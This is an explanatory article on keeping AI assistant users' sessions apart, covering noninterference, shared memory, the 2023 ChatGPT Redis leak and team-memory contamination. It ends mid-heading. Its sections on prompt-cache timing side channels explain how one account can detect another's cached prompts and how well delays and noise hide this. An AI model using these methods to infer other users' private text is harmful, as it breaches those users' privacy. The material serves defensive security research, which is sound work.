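# Session isolation, learning across users and misuse detection in AI assistants

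## How information can pass between users of one assistant

Session isolation is the rule that nothing from one user's session with an AI assistant may affect or appear in another user's session. A session is one continuous conversation or task. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini serve millions of people from the same models and machines, so the provider, the company that runs the assistant, has to build isolation into the system. Strict isolation protects privacy and stops one user from changing the answers that another receives. However, it also means that other users don't benefit from what one person has taught the assistant, the model does not improve from use, and a fraud spread over fifty accounts may look to the provider like fifty harmless conversations.

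### Where an answer comes from

A language model writes by repeatedly calculating which piece of text is likely to come next. The result depends on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set by training, and on the text in its context window. *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, Anthropic's tutorial for users of its assistant Claude, places everything the model knows in either the weights or the context window. Anthropic's *Context windows* defines the context window as all the text the model can refer to while it generates a response, including the response itself.

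The model's weights normally stay fixed while it answers. *Memento-Skills* (2026), a paper about agents (assistants that carry out tasks in many steps), says that most developers deploy a frozen model because continual updates cost too much and are too complex. Until the provider installs a new version, different users get answers from a model with exactly the same weights.

The model therefore seems to remember a conversation only because the software sends the whole conversation again with every new message. Anthropic describes its interface for developers as stateless for this reason, though an option now in testing lets the server hold a conversation for a short time and delete it within an hour of its last use. The window also contains text the user never typed, such as the provider's standing instructions, documents, search results and descriptions of the tools the model may use. In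 the largest Claude models, it can hold a million tokens (words or pieces of words), or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*.

Memory between sessions also works through the context window. In Anthropic's example, a user states a preference on Tuesday and Claude writes a note. On Thursday, the software places that note in a new conversation ahead of the user's first message, which changes Claude's answer even though its weights are the same. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with frozen weights kept an external memory of corrections and of which attempts had succeeded. With the model Mistral Large, it succeeded on the first try 2.6 times as often as the same kind of agent with a fixed document collection. Fixed weights therefore do not guarantee that an assistant treats its users separately, because that depends on who can write to the memory and whose sessions read from it.

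### Sessions, accounts and tenants

An account is the provider's record of a user, with a login, settings and usually a history of past sessions. Accounts are grouped under a tenant, a customer organisation whose data the provider keeps separate from that of other customers on the same service. Microsoft's *Architect multitenant solutions on Azure*, a guide for software builders, distinguishes tenants from users and counts all the people from one organisation as a single tenant. A hospital that buys an assistant for 4,000 employees is one tenant with 4,000 accounts and any number of sessions.

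Whether information should pass between users can depend on which boundary it would cross. A ward's notes on how to fill in a discharge form may be useful to other accounts inside the hospital, which may have bought the product for that purpose, but it would be a breach if the same notes reached another hospital.

An account also does not always correspond to one person. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on how assistants affect people other than their user, describes shared accounts that exposed one person's prompts and answers to the others, and shared voice assistants that revealed a sensitive disclosure to whoever asked next. Perfect separation between accounts would not have prevented either exposure. One person can also hold twenty accounts and appear to be twenty users.

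### Four channels

Suppose A and B have separate accounts with the same assistant and have never met. Information from A's activity can reach B through the machines that compute the answers, through stored memory, through training, or through the provider's monitoring.

The serving infrastructure (the machines and their software) processes many people's requests together and saves intermediate results for reuse. *Securing the Agent* (2026), a design for assistants that serve several companies, lets all tenants share the model itself and isolates only the text that goes into each prompt. Without sharing, 200 tenants using three models each would need 600 installations instead of three. The argument for sharing is sound for the model's weights, which no request alters, but weaker for the temporary data kept alongside them. In the experiments of *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026), one tenant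 could restore another's saved conversation in all 200 trials, before the model had generated a word.

Stored memory consists of notes, records and documents that outlast a session. If several users' entries are stored together, a search run for one user can return another's. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) traces this failure in one of the systems it covers. This can happen without an attacker, because a search that ranks entries by relevance ignores who wrote them unless its designers add a check.

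Information can also pass between users through training, since a provider can use conversations and ratings to adjust the weights of the next version. According to Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training*, the company may use consumer chats to improve its models if the user allows it, or if the user submits them with the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. *Securing the Agent* acknowledges that a model may reproduce what it absorbed in training no matter which documents the system lets into the context window, and that a separate model for every tenant would be too expensive at scale.

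In monitoring, the provider analyzes conversations for signs of misuse, and it can combine evidence from many accounts. It can then ban users, warn other companies, or change the filters that determine which requests the assistant will answer.

| Channel | What A's activity leaves behind | Who or what reads it | When it can affect B | Whether the provider can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving infrastructure | Load on the machines, saved intermediate results, saved conversations | The software that handles other requests | At once, or for as long as the data remains | The data expires or the provider deletes it, but B cannot unsee a disclosure |
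| Stored memory | Notes, records, documents | The model, in any later session with access | From the next session that retrieves the entry | Usually, by deleting the entry and everything copied from it |
| Training | Small changes to the weights | Everyone who uses the new version | When the provider releases that version | With difficulty, since deleting the chat leaves the weights as they are |
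| Monitoring | Flags, case files, labelled examples for filters | The provider's staff and detection software | When the provider bans an account or changes a filter | It can lift a ban or correct a filter, but cannot recall a report to the police |

Deletion from memory is less dependable than the table suggests. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* notes that deletion and access controls for memories involving several users did not always work consistently for all of those users.

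### Isolation as noninterference

The rule "nothing may affect another user's session" needs an exact meaning before anyone can check it. Goguen and Meseguer (1982) gave one for computer systems in general in *Security Policies and Security Models*. They called it noninterference, which means that what one group of users does has no effect on what another group can see.

They treat the system as a machine that is always in some state. A user gives a command, and the command may move the machine to a new state. A second function determines, for each state, what each user sees. Let *w* be a history, that is, a list of commands in order, each with the name of the user who gave it. Write view(*u*, *w*) for what user *u* sees once the machine has started from its initial state and worked through *w*. For a group of users *G*, let P(*w*) be the same history with every command from members of *G*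 struck out and the rest left in order. Then *G* does not interfere with a second group *G′* if, for every possible history *w* and every user *u* in *G′*,

view(*u*, *w*) = view(*u*, P(*w*)).

User A interferes with user B if, for at least one history of actions, deleting everything A did and rerunning the machine changes what B sees. Goguen and Meseguer call a group of users isolated when it and the other users do not interfere with each other, and a system completely isolated when every user is isolated.

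The equation defines noninterference without referring to security mechanisms such as passwords, encryption or access lists. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, sees this as its advantage over older definitions. Those definitions described a mechanism for enforcing security, so they gave no guidance where the mechanism proved inadequate. Noninterference covers any route from A to B, including ones the designers never thought of.

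Goguen and Meseguer's 1982 definition needs two adjustments before it fits a language model. First, their machine is deterministic, whereas an assistant usually picks its words partly by chance, so the test has to compare the probabilities of B's possible answers. Second, the test must specify what B can observe. Goguen and Meseguer assume that their output function contains all the information the system gives to users. But if an answer arrives sooner because someone else recently sent a prompt with the same opening, B may learn something from the delay alone, and the system fails the test even if its wording passes. The definition also takes the identity of users for granted, as Goguen and Meseguer say, so it does not cover leaks between family members who share one login.

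An everyday case from each channel shows how strict the test is.

*Serving.* User B can ask the same question twice and get slightly different answers, even when the assistant is set to always choose the most probable next token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this to other users' traffic. The server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so the order affects the result: 0.1 plus 10²⁰ minus 10²⁰ gives 0 from left to right, but 0.1 if the subtraction is done first. The differences are usually far smaller, but one can change which of two almost equally probable words the assistant chooses. User A's request can therefore change B's answer by making the batch larger, which violates noninterference even though none of A's text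 reaches B. Engineers can restore noninterference by fixing the order of addition regardless of load, but this slows the system somewhat, and few users would ask for it on privacy grounds.

*Memory.* Suppose user A tells the assistant that a client wants prices in euros, and the assistant saves this in a memory that A's team shares. The next day A's colleague B asks for a quotation and gets it in euros. Without A's message, the quotation would have been in dollars. This is also interference, and the team wanted it. If the assistant had saved the note in A's personal memory instead, it would not have affected B's quotation.

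Information can also pass from user A to user B through training. For example, A gives a rambling answer a thumbs-down, and the provider trains its next version on that rating and millions of others. The new weights would be slightly different without A's rating, so the strict test fails, even if B could never notice the difference. The test would also fail if the new model recited A's telephone number, and a yes-or-no definition can't distinguish the two cases. Training therefore requires a measure of how much a person's data changes the result, such as user-level differential privacy, which is a mathematical limit on the combined effect of all of one user's data.

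*Monitoring.* A asks for a hundred forged letters from a bank. Detection software flags the session, and an employee of the provider reads it. If the provider does nothing more, B's answers stay the same, so A has not interfered with B, even though a stranger has read A's messages. But A has interfered with B if the provider then adds the letters to the training examples for its fraud filter, and the new filter blocks B, who teaches pensioners to recognise scams, from getting a specimen letter.

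### What the model tells others and what the provider observes

The forged letters illustrate a distinction that most of the later arguments depend on. Information about A may flow into what the model tells other people, or only into what the provider observes. A provider can forbid the first and allow the second. Someone who worries that a rival will read a business plan cares mostly about the first flow. A promise that no other user will ever see a chat doesn't help with the second, which matters to people who fear the provider itself or a court order served on it.

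Goguen and Meseguer call a group of users invisible if it does not interfere with anyone outside it, because its members "can see without being seen". A provider that read chats but never acted on them would be invisible in this sense, but it would also protect nobody. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes using what it learned to strengthen its safeguards and sharing intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. Stronger safeguards apply to people who had no part in the original misuse. Monitoring can also feed the training channel, since Anthropic may use chats flagged for safety review to train models for its Safeguards team.

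Such a provider therefore wants a policy under which A may affect the provider and the provider may affect B, but A may not affect B directly. Rushby studied policies of this kind, such as one for a military system in which secret material can reach a lower level of clearance only through a trusted "Downgrader". The ordinary test cannot express such a policy. Removing A's messages changes the retrained filter, so the test flags a violation even though the influence took the permitted route. Rushby's remedy, taken from earlier work by Haigh and Young, is to remove an action of A's from the history only if no permitted intermediary acted after it. For an assistant, this means that nothing A does may change what B sees until the provider has taken some step of its own, such as a ban or a new filter.

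The rule determines who may pass information on, but not how much. Rushby treats what the intermediary must do as a separate problem, and for AI assistants it is the harder one. Training and monitoring both satisfy the rule, since a new model also reaches B only when the provider releases it, but they differ in how much they can reveal about A. A model trained on A's chats might repeat A's words to B. A ban or a filter gives B only a yes or a no, which reveals far less about A, though B can lose access to the service if the no is mistaken.

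## How sessions are kept apart in the serving system, and how that has failed

When user B sends a question, the provider's software identifies B, assembles the model's input, runs the model on a processor that also serves other users, and stores a record of the exchange. The software has to track B's identity correctly at every step, because the model cannot check whose text is in its context window.

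### One request from login to log

The software first authenticates B by matching a login or secret key to an account. Anthropic lets a business customer divide its account into workspaces, for example one per department, and a key limited to one workspace can reach only that workspace's data. A mistake in authentication is especially serious because every later check, even if it works correctly, then relies on the wrong identity.

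Next, the software fills the context window. Users stay apart here only if it fetches no notes or documents that B may not read.

The request then joins a batch. Sun and Xiao (2026) found in *Where the Savings Go* that the mainstream serving engines (the programs that run the model) all work in short steps. With its standard settings on one type of processor, the engine vLLM handles up to 2,048 tokens per step. It continues the requests already in progress and uses the remaining capacity to read new prompts in order of arrival, so A's and B's text can pass through the processor together. The engine records which blocks of memory belong to which request and calculates B's next word only from B's blocks. Apart from the small rounding differences described earlier, A's words have no effect on B's answer, though a long prompt from A can make B wait.

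While the engine reads a prompt, it produces intermediate results and may keep them in case another request begins with the same text. Unless the provider configures it otherwise, the engine may reuse these results for any user.

Finally, the software saves the conversation to B's history. The provider usually keeps another copy to check for abuse. OpenAI keeps this copy for up to 30 days by default. An account label on each record and rules about which programs and employees may open it keep B's log separate from A's.

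### Separate stores and filtered stores

A provider can keep its users' notes and documents apart in two ways. It can give each user a separate store, so the software has to open a particular user's store before it can search anything. Or it can put everyone's entries in one large store, label each entry with its owner, and add a condition to every search so that it returns only the most relevant entries belonging to a particular user.

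Suppose a programmer adds a feature that suggests related notes and forgets the condition that limits the search to the current user's notes. The search still returns relevant notes without an error message, but they come from all users. Tests may not reveal the mistake, because a test database often holds only one person's notes. If each user has a separate store, forgetting to specify which one to search produces an error, because the search has no store to run on.

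The risk also grows as the product adds more code that searches the store. If the software searches the store from 60 places in the code, and programmers independently forget the condition 1% of the time, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%. A provider can reduce this risk by having the database add the condition to every search, so that programmers only have to get it right in one place.

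| Event | A store for each user | One store with owner labels |
|---|---|---|
| A programmer forgets to specify the user | The search fails | The search covers everyone's entries |
| The software attaches the wrong user's identity | It opens the wrong user's store | It returns the wrong user's entries |
| A user asks for deletion | The provider deletes one store | The provider must find every entry with that label |
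| The provider changes the storage format | It must convert every store | It converts one store |

AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business for agent builders, recommends an approach in between. The builder divides one memory service into namespaces, which work like folders. A template such as /support-agent/{actorId}/preferences gives each user a folder, and the software fills in the user's identifier when it makes the call. A separate access policy limits which folders each agent may open. The service rejects requests from the agent's code for any other folder, whereas no such check catches a forgotten filter.

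This protection depends on how narrow the policy is. If one support agent serves all customers and is allowed to open every folder under /support-agent/, a request with the wrong customer's identifier will still succeed. To block that request, the policy would have to restrict access by the current session's customer as well as by agent.

AWS accepts folders that a builder shares on purpose, such as one holding a product manual for all support agents, but warns against sharing by default. Builders should have to grant access across partitions explicitly, and an alarm should go off when an agent tries to read outside its own partition.

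### The ChatGPT fault of March 2023

In March 2023, ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other users' conversations. According to OpenAI, the cause was a bug in the serving software rather than the language model. The bug was in redis-py, an open-source library for communicating with a temporary data store called Redis.

OpenAI kept user information in Redis so that it didn't have to query its main database for every request. Its servers shared a pool of connections to Redis. A server would send a request over a connection, collect the reply, and return the connection to the pool. If the server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply, the reply stayed in the connection, and an unrelated request could receive it.

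The mix-up usually produced an error, but sometimes the leftover reply was of the type the software expected, and the software accepted it. The problem became acute at 1 a.m. Pacific time on March 20, when a change to OpenAI's server caused a spike in cancellations.

Besides the titles, users may have seen the first message of a stranger's new conversation. The bug may also have exposed payment information of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. This included names, email and payment addresses, and the type, expiry date and last four digits of their credit cards, but never full card numbers. Some confirmation emails went to the wrong people. OpenAI believed that strangers actually saw the data of extremely few users, because a stranger would have had to open one of those emails or a particular subscription page during the window.

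During the fault, the software had in effect used the order of replies to decide which user each belonged to. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline, fixed the bug, and added checks that data from Redis belongs to the user who requested it. These checks matter more than the bug fix because they can also catch mix-ups with other causes.

### Why response time can reveal another user's text

Before a model writes its first word, it has to process the whole prompt. For each token, it calculates sets of numbers, called keys and values, which it uses again for every later token. These numbers depend only on the text up to that point. If two prompts have the same first 5,000 tokens, the engine can calculate the numbers for that part once and reuse them without changing what the model does, which is called prompt caching. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) calculates that, for a 128,000-token prompt,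 the wait for the first token is 25 seconds with an empty cache and 3.7 seconds if 90% of the prompt is already cached.

B can also notice from the shorter wait that someone else recently sent the same opening. B learns nothing more, and can learn this only about a text that B already has or can guess. But that may be enough for a negotiator who has obtained a draft contract and wants to know whether the other side is working on it.

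*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) traces the leak to engines looking up stored results by text alone, without checking who sent it. This is the same mistake as the forgotten filter, except that B benefits from A's entry without receiving its contents.

Gu, Li and colleagues tested whether this happened in commercial services in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025). In September and October 2024, they sent prompts made of random letters to 17 providers, so that a match with a real user's prompt was practically impossible. One account sent a prompt, and another account then sent one with the same first 95%. The researchers compared 250 response times from such pairs with 250 for new prompts. Without a shared cache, both sets of times should follow the same distribution. They tested for sharing within one account, then within an organisation, then between strangers, and reported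 caching only if a difference that large had less than a 1 in 100 million chance of arising by accident.

The test detected prompt caching at eight providers, and seven of these shared a cache among all users. The exception was Anthropic, whose cache worked only within an organisation, as its documentation stated. OpenAI's chat model had the same limit, but OpenAI is among the seven because it shared a cache among all users of an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for search. Eight is a minimum, because DeepSeek also cached prompts, separately for each user, but the test found no difference in its response times.

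Gu and colleagues could not reconstruct a prompt they did not already know. A single wrong token breaks the match, and each attempt adds the guessed text to the cache, which distorts the next measurement. They informed the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or updating their documentation.

Anthropic, in *Prompt caching*, and OpenAI now say they do not share caches between organisations, and Microsoft says it does not share them between subscriptions to its cloud service. Anthropic has also separated caches by workspace since February 5, 2026, according to *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026). These limits protect business customers from each other, but a company may serve 100,000 people through a single account. The provider treats those people as one customer, so they can share a cache unless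 the company tells the provider to separate them.

### Attempts to hide the time saved

Delaying fast answers until they look like slow ones, an option Gu and colleagues mention, would still save processor time but would not hide the saving. Sun and Xiao show that when the engine skips part of one prompt, it starts every request waiting behind it sooner. An observer can therefore detect the saving in the timing of other requests, even if the provider disguises the original one perfectly.

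The leak score is how often the observer answers "cached" when that is true, minus how often they do so when it is false. The score is 0 for guessing and 1 for an observer who is always right. On a server running at up to half its capacity with recorded real-world traffic, a single test scored at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more. Reducing the score to 0.1 required random delays averaging 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per response, which can add more time than the cache saves.

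Busy servers offer less protection against timing attacks than they appear to. In *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, Abu Bakar (2026) timed responses on a server in everyday use, then added artificial traffic. The chance that response times correctly ranked a cached prompt against an uncached one fell from 65% to 53%, where 50% is guessing. Abu Bakar does not call this a defence, and Sun and Xiao's results support that caution. With traffic on their server, the direct response time for a 1,024-token text scored at most 0.19, but the indirect measurement remained almost certain.

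Even with an accurate test, many positive results will be false if few of the candidate texts are in the cache. Sun and Xiao estimate that if one in 100 is, a positive result may be right only 62% of the time. If one in 1,000 is, the figure may be as low as 14%. The danger is greater when the observer has only a few candidates to choose from. In one experiment, the observer knew when a user asked a question and had to identify which of four passages the assistant had looked up first. The observer was right 97% of the time on an idle server and 85% of the time at half capacity, compared with 25% by chance.

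Sun and Xiao also prove that better engineering cannot remove the conflict. A customer can benefit from a stranger's cached text only through something observable, such as a faster answer or a lower bill, which also reveals that the text was cached. If a customer within the normal usage limits can detect nothing, they gain nothing from other people's text, and only the provider keeps the saving. If the provider tolerates a small leak ε, the gain from text written by *k* other accounts is at most on the order of *k*ε. Sun and Xiao therefore recommend a separate cache for each group of users who trust one another. The engine can do this by adding a group-specific value, called a salt, to the code it uses to look up stored results.

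### What a cache for each user costs

Gu and colleagues expected separate caches to reduce performance only slightly, because strangers seldom send prompts with long identical openings. In the later tests reported in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025), however, full separation added 50% to the wait for the first token with Qwen-235B and 118% with DeepSeek-R1. Pennas and colleagues found that separation had almost no performance penalty when users repeated only their own prompts, but when all the repetition was between users, the separate caches never contained a match.

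Anthropic's prices show how much sharing a cache between customers can save. A million input tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 cost $8 normally, $10 if the system also stores them for five minutes, and $0.20 if it reads them from the cache. Suppose a company puts 50,000 tokens of instructions and product manual at the start of every prompt, and 1,000 customers ask one question each in quick succession. These tokens cost about $10.50 in total if the customers share one cache, and $400 if they don't. If each customer asks ten questions in a row, the total is about $100 with sharing. Without sharing it is about $590, since customers can still reuse their own caches.

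The company wrote those 50,000 tokens itself, so it can share them safely and separate only what follows. *Governing the KV Cache* describes such a design, in which the salt applies from the point where a request departs from the common template. If every request starts with the same manual, a fast response to the manual reveals nothing about any customer. Sun and Xiao point out that an observer can still detect which template someone has used, which could reveal a patient's illness if a clinic has a template for each one.

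Deciding what to share based on its content is riskier. SafeKV, the system in the 2025 tests, looks for private information and shares the rest, which reduced the extra wait from 50% to 12% with Qwen-235B and from 118% to 34% with DeepSeek-R1. But the version that Pennas and colleagues rebuilt missed about 3% of prompts containing secrets, including "I pick up insulin weekly". Their own system, CacheSolidarity, restricts a text once a second user has reused it. Compared with separate caches, it allowed up to 70% more reuse and shortened waits by up to 30%. But it still allows the first reuse, which Sun and Xiao detected with a score of about 0.98. Pennas and colleagues call full separation the only reliable choice for users who need absolute security.

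### Exposure through shared links

A sharing feature can also expose conversations to strangers, even when the serving system has kept every session apart. On October 18, 2026, the security firm Claroc reported that it had located more than 6,800 shared pages from Muse, a personal agent that Meta had launched six weeks earlier. Human Resources Director's *Meta Muse AI stops sharing feature as corporate leaks exposed* (2026) describes two of them, a calendar of dozens of employees' holidays and a job candidate's notes for a confidential call with an AI company. Washenko (2026) writes in *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed* that the researchers accessed 6,800 conversations, but Claroc opened only a few hundred of the links it located.

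Muse users had created these pages themselves. The share button made a link that never expired and opened for anyone who had it, so the random code in the address served as the only password. TechSpot's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after sensitive documents turn up in shared chats* (2026) explains that Muse put both the conversation's title and this code in the hostname, the part of a web address that a computer looks up in the internet's directory before it opens a page. Commercial services record such lookups and make them searchable, so once someone had opened a shared page, its title and code could both appear in those records.

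Claroc did not bypass any login and found no evidence of misuse. Meta paused the feature while it considered how to make the links harder to discover. Noninterference between sessions would not have prevented the exposure, because the users had chosen to share the information and had misjudged only how widely it would spread. Meta could limit such exposure by making links expire, requiring recipients to log in, or moving the code to a part of the address that directory lookups leave out.

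## Memory for one person and memory shared by a team

Muse users published their conversations by pressing a share button. An assistant with persistent memory continually saves notes and reads them into later sessions, usually without asking. If each note is used only for the person it came from, the provider can still keep users' information fully separate. But colleagues often want the assistant to use what it learned from the rest of their team, and then a note that is right for one person can produce a wrong answer for another.

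### How a note reaches a later answer

The assistant first has to save something, either because the user tells it to remember a fact or because it picks out facts by itself. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves entries by topic while the user is still chatting. A small number of organisations have an older version that summarises a user's chats every 24 hours. If a deadline changes, that version may keep using the old date until its next summary.

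These notes are copies, so they can last longer than the conversation. Anthropic does not remove memory entries when a user deletes the chat they came from, and OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* gives a similar warning about saved memories. To make ChatGPT forget a fact, the user has to delete the saved memory, the original chat and any file that contains the fact, and disconnect any app that contains it.

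Next, the software has to find the notes that matter for a new request. It can put a handful of short notes into every session, but a large store needs a search. A common method turns each text into a list of numbers, chosen so that texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The software then compares the request's list *p* with each note's list *q* by their cosine similarity:

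similarity(*p*, *q*) = (*p* · *q*) / (|*p*| × |*q*|).

The result is 1 if the two lists point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Real lists have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. A request at (4, 3) and a note at (3, 4) score (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while the same request and a note at (−3, 4) score 0.

Finally, the software adds the best-scoring notes to the context window. The score measures only how similar two texts are, so a price list from 2025 may score almost as well as its replacement from 2026.

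### Personalisation without other people's data

A personal assistant needs continuity across one user's sessions, but no information from other users. The notes it keeps for user B would be the same if user A had never used it, so personal memory passes the noninterference test.

Memory for one person can also be useful by itself. *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Tencent, a Chinese technology company, designed and ran a test of whether an agent still applied information about a user after long use. Accuracy rose from 48% to 76% when the agent kept a lasting profile of the user.

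Several workplace assistants keep a separate memory for each user. Glean's *Configure memory settings* says the company does not share memory data across users. According to Google Cloud's *Configure personalization and memory*, Gemini Enterprise builds a personal memory for each employee from past conversations and any email, calendar and documents the employee connects. The feature is on by default, but an administrator can turn it off for everyone.

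On August 25, 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* announced a single memory for chat and Cowork, the version of Claude that carries out longer tasks. If a user explains in chat how their team defines its metrics, Cowork uses those definitions in the next quarterly review. The change doesn't give other users access to that memory, but a remark from a private chat can now influence a document that Cowork drafts for the user's manager.

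By default, Claude does not save sensitive topics such as health, religion or politics in memory. Users can allow Claude to save these topics, for example so that it remembers a gluten allergy when it suggests recipes, and they then see a notice each time it does. Claude never saves government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history or immigration status, even if the user asks.

A user may also need to keep parts of their own work separate, as when a consultant advises two competing firms from one account. Claude keeps a memory for each project and does not use it in other projects, but it can use that memory in chats outside projects unless the consultant changes a setting. Even strict isolation between accounts would not prevent a mix-up in those chats.

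Employer-paid accounts also need rules about who controls the memory. Anthropic lets an organisation's owners turn memory off for everyone, but owners cannot turn it on for a member or open that member's entries. Exports of conversation history do include those entries, however. In most organisations created since October 31, 2026, memory is on by default for each member. In older ones, members have to turn it on themselves.

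### What a team gains by sharing

In Google Cloud's example of personal memory, a user tells Gemini that Roberto Moreno should review all new proposals for "Project Walby". Reynar (2026), in *Google's company memory is personal*, objects that this rule applies to everyone who writes such a proposal, but only one person's assistant has learned it. If a colleague asks who the reviewer is, the assistant searches the company's messages and may find an older thread that names someone else. When Moreno hands the project over, everyone whose assistant saved the rule has to correct it separately.

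Reynar's company sells shared memory for teams, so it benefits from this argument, but keeping one memory per person does cause the problem. If 30 people each have a copy of the rule, the team has to correct it 30 times, instead of once in a shared entry.

Sharing can also save work. Tencent Cloud's *TencentDB Agent Memory Tops 20,000 GitHub Stars in 90 Days* (2026) describes development teams that repeatedly explain a project's background and rebuild solutions they already had. Kerner reports that the company launched Team Memory in beta in August 2026. It stores past conversations, pages made from project documents, a map of the team's code, and "Skills", which are procedures taken from completed work. If one developer's agent finds the cause of a fault, the team can review the method and let everyone's agents use it. New entries are private until their owner shares them with a colleague,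 an agent or the whole team.

OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT* explains that everyone in a shared project can use its chats, files and instructions, but that ChatGPT cannot use members' memories from outside the project. Even if the owner later removes all the other members, the project cannot go back to using the owner's personal memory.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) presents a version of Claude that joins a team's channels in Slack, a workplace messaging service. In July, according to *How Claude Tag works*, Claude saved what it learned in any public channel to a memory that every channel in the workspace could use. By October, Anthropic had given each channel its own notes and reserved the workspace notes for matters that apply everywhere. A convention that matters only in the data engineers' channel should therefore no longer affect Claude's answers in the analysts' channel.

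Claude reads the workspace notes when working in a private channel but can add to them only from a public one. If a public channel later becomes private, the workspace notes Claude saved from it remain until an owner of the organisation deletes them.

A team can also find mistakes more easily in Claude's memory than in ChatGPT's. Anyone in a Slack channel can ask Claude to list its notes and correct them. ChatGPT has no such list for a project's memory, so members who suspect that an old conversation is misleading ChatGPT have to work out which one, then delete it or move it out of the project.

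### Permissions that follow each note

The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) found that systems with several agents usually either share the whole memory, which leaks private information, or give each agent its own store, which stops knowledge from spreading. Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues (2025) had already proposed an approach between these extremes in *Collaborative Memory*.

Their system puts each note in either a private tier, which only the user it came from can read, or a shared tier. Every note carries a permanent record of when the system created it, for which user, with which agents, and from which resources, such as a database. Two lists, which the company can change at any time, determine which agents each user may call and which resources each agent may use.

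Write agents(*m*) for the agents that helped create note *m*, and resources(*m*) for the resources they used. When agent *a* works for user *u* at time *t*, it can receive *m* only if

agents(*m*) ⊆ agents(*u*, *t*) and resources(*m*) ⊆ resources(*a*, *t*),

where the right-hand sides are what *u* may call and what *a* may use at that moment, and ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. Suppose a financial analyst asks the finance agent about next year's margins, and the answer becomes a shared note. A strategy director who may call the finance agent can benefit from it, but a market researcher who may not call that agent cannot. If the company withdraws the director's access on Friday, the note is out of reach from Friday, and nobody has to find and delete it.

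This condition does not depend on who wrote the note, so the system has to protect the private tier separately. When an agent answers from an old note and the system stores that answer as a new note, the system must also copy the old note's provenance to the new one. If it recorded only the resources opened for the new answer, and the agent had not opened the database, the record would be empty. The empty set is a subset of every set, so the second half of the test would always succeed.

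In the first experiment, five users could all call six agents, each with its own knowledge base. Sharing memory reduced calls to these knowledge bases by up to 61% when half of the questions overlapped between users, and by 59% at 75% overlap. Average accuracy stayed above 90%, slightly better than with separate memories. A second test gave four business roles different permissions. Sharing still reduced the number of calls, but the test did not measure accuracy because its 200 questions had no fixed answers.

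In the third experiment, the researchers repeated the same 100 science questions while granting and then withdrawing permissions. Accuracy rose as access expanded and fell as it shrank, and users reached only the agents and resources they had permission to use at the time.

The savings are plausible for teams whose members ask similar questions, but the researchers simulated the users, chose the amount of overlap, and counted calls rather than time or money. Rezazadeh and colleagues warn that a language model can occasionally breach the policies. *AIM* (2026) reduces this risk by enforcing access in the search index, so a search for one user cannot return another's private notes whatever the model does.

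A factual question usually has the same answer for everyone, so a colleague's correct answer is safe to reuse. Many workplace notes are different because they record how one person wanted a particular job done.

### When a colleague's rule does not apply

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *No Attacker Needed* and call it unintentional cross-user contamination. One person gives the agent an instruction that is reasonable for their own task, and the agent later applies it to someone else's task. Everyone involved is honest, and all of them may be entitled to read the stored instruction.

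They describe an agent with shared memory by three functions. If *S* is the memory and user *u* makes request *x*, the agent first reads what seems relevant, then answers, then writes:

- read: *z* = R(*S*, *u*, *x*)
- answer: (*y*, *a*) = f(*u*, *x*, *z*), where *y* is the reply and *a* is any action taken
- write: *S*⁺ = W(*S*, *u*, *x*, *y*, *a*)

To test for contamination, the researchers run a later user's request once with *S* and once with *S*⁺, which also contains the earlier user's interaction. The added entry counts as contamination if it makes the result worse. This test resembles the noninterference test but allows helpful influence, which is why teams share a memory.

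In the main example, user A asks a hospital's agent to count last year's patients. The agent takes this to mean the calendar year and correctly answers 0. User B asks the same question but specifies the past 12 months, and the agent correctly answers 2 and stores B's definition. When user C asks A's original question, the agent uses B's definition and answers 2 instead of 0.

This is semantic contamination, in which an old note changes how the agent interprets a word. A note can also change how the agent presents or processes a result, which Yang and colleagues call transformation contamination. After one user asked for answers of only "zero" or "nonzero", another user asked how many hospital visits a patient had made and got "nonzero" instead of 1. In procedural contamination, the agent reuses a method from an earlier request. One user asked for the most frequent procedures, with each patient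 counted once. The next user wanted the total number of procedures but got a ranking based on patients.

The researchers wrote 34 such instructions, all harmless in their original setting. They used 25 with EHRAgent, which writes code to answer questions about hospital records, and tested it on two databases, MIMIC-III and eICU. They used the other nine in a simulated Slack workspace, where the agent could see everyone's conversation history. All the tests used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers paired each instruction with up to three later tasks that the agent had completed correctly without it, and ran each pair three times.

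The added interaction spoiled 60% of the runs on MIMIC-III, 71% on eICU and 57% in Slack. In one Slack case, a user confirmed that the #general channel was only for official announcements. Later, someone asked the agent to post a survey in the channel with the most members. That was #general, but the agent posted it in #random, which halved its reach.

### Why cleaning the text left the code

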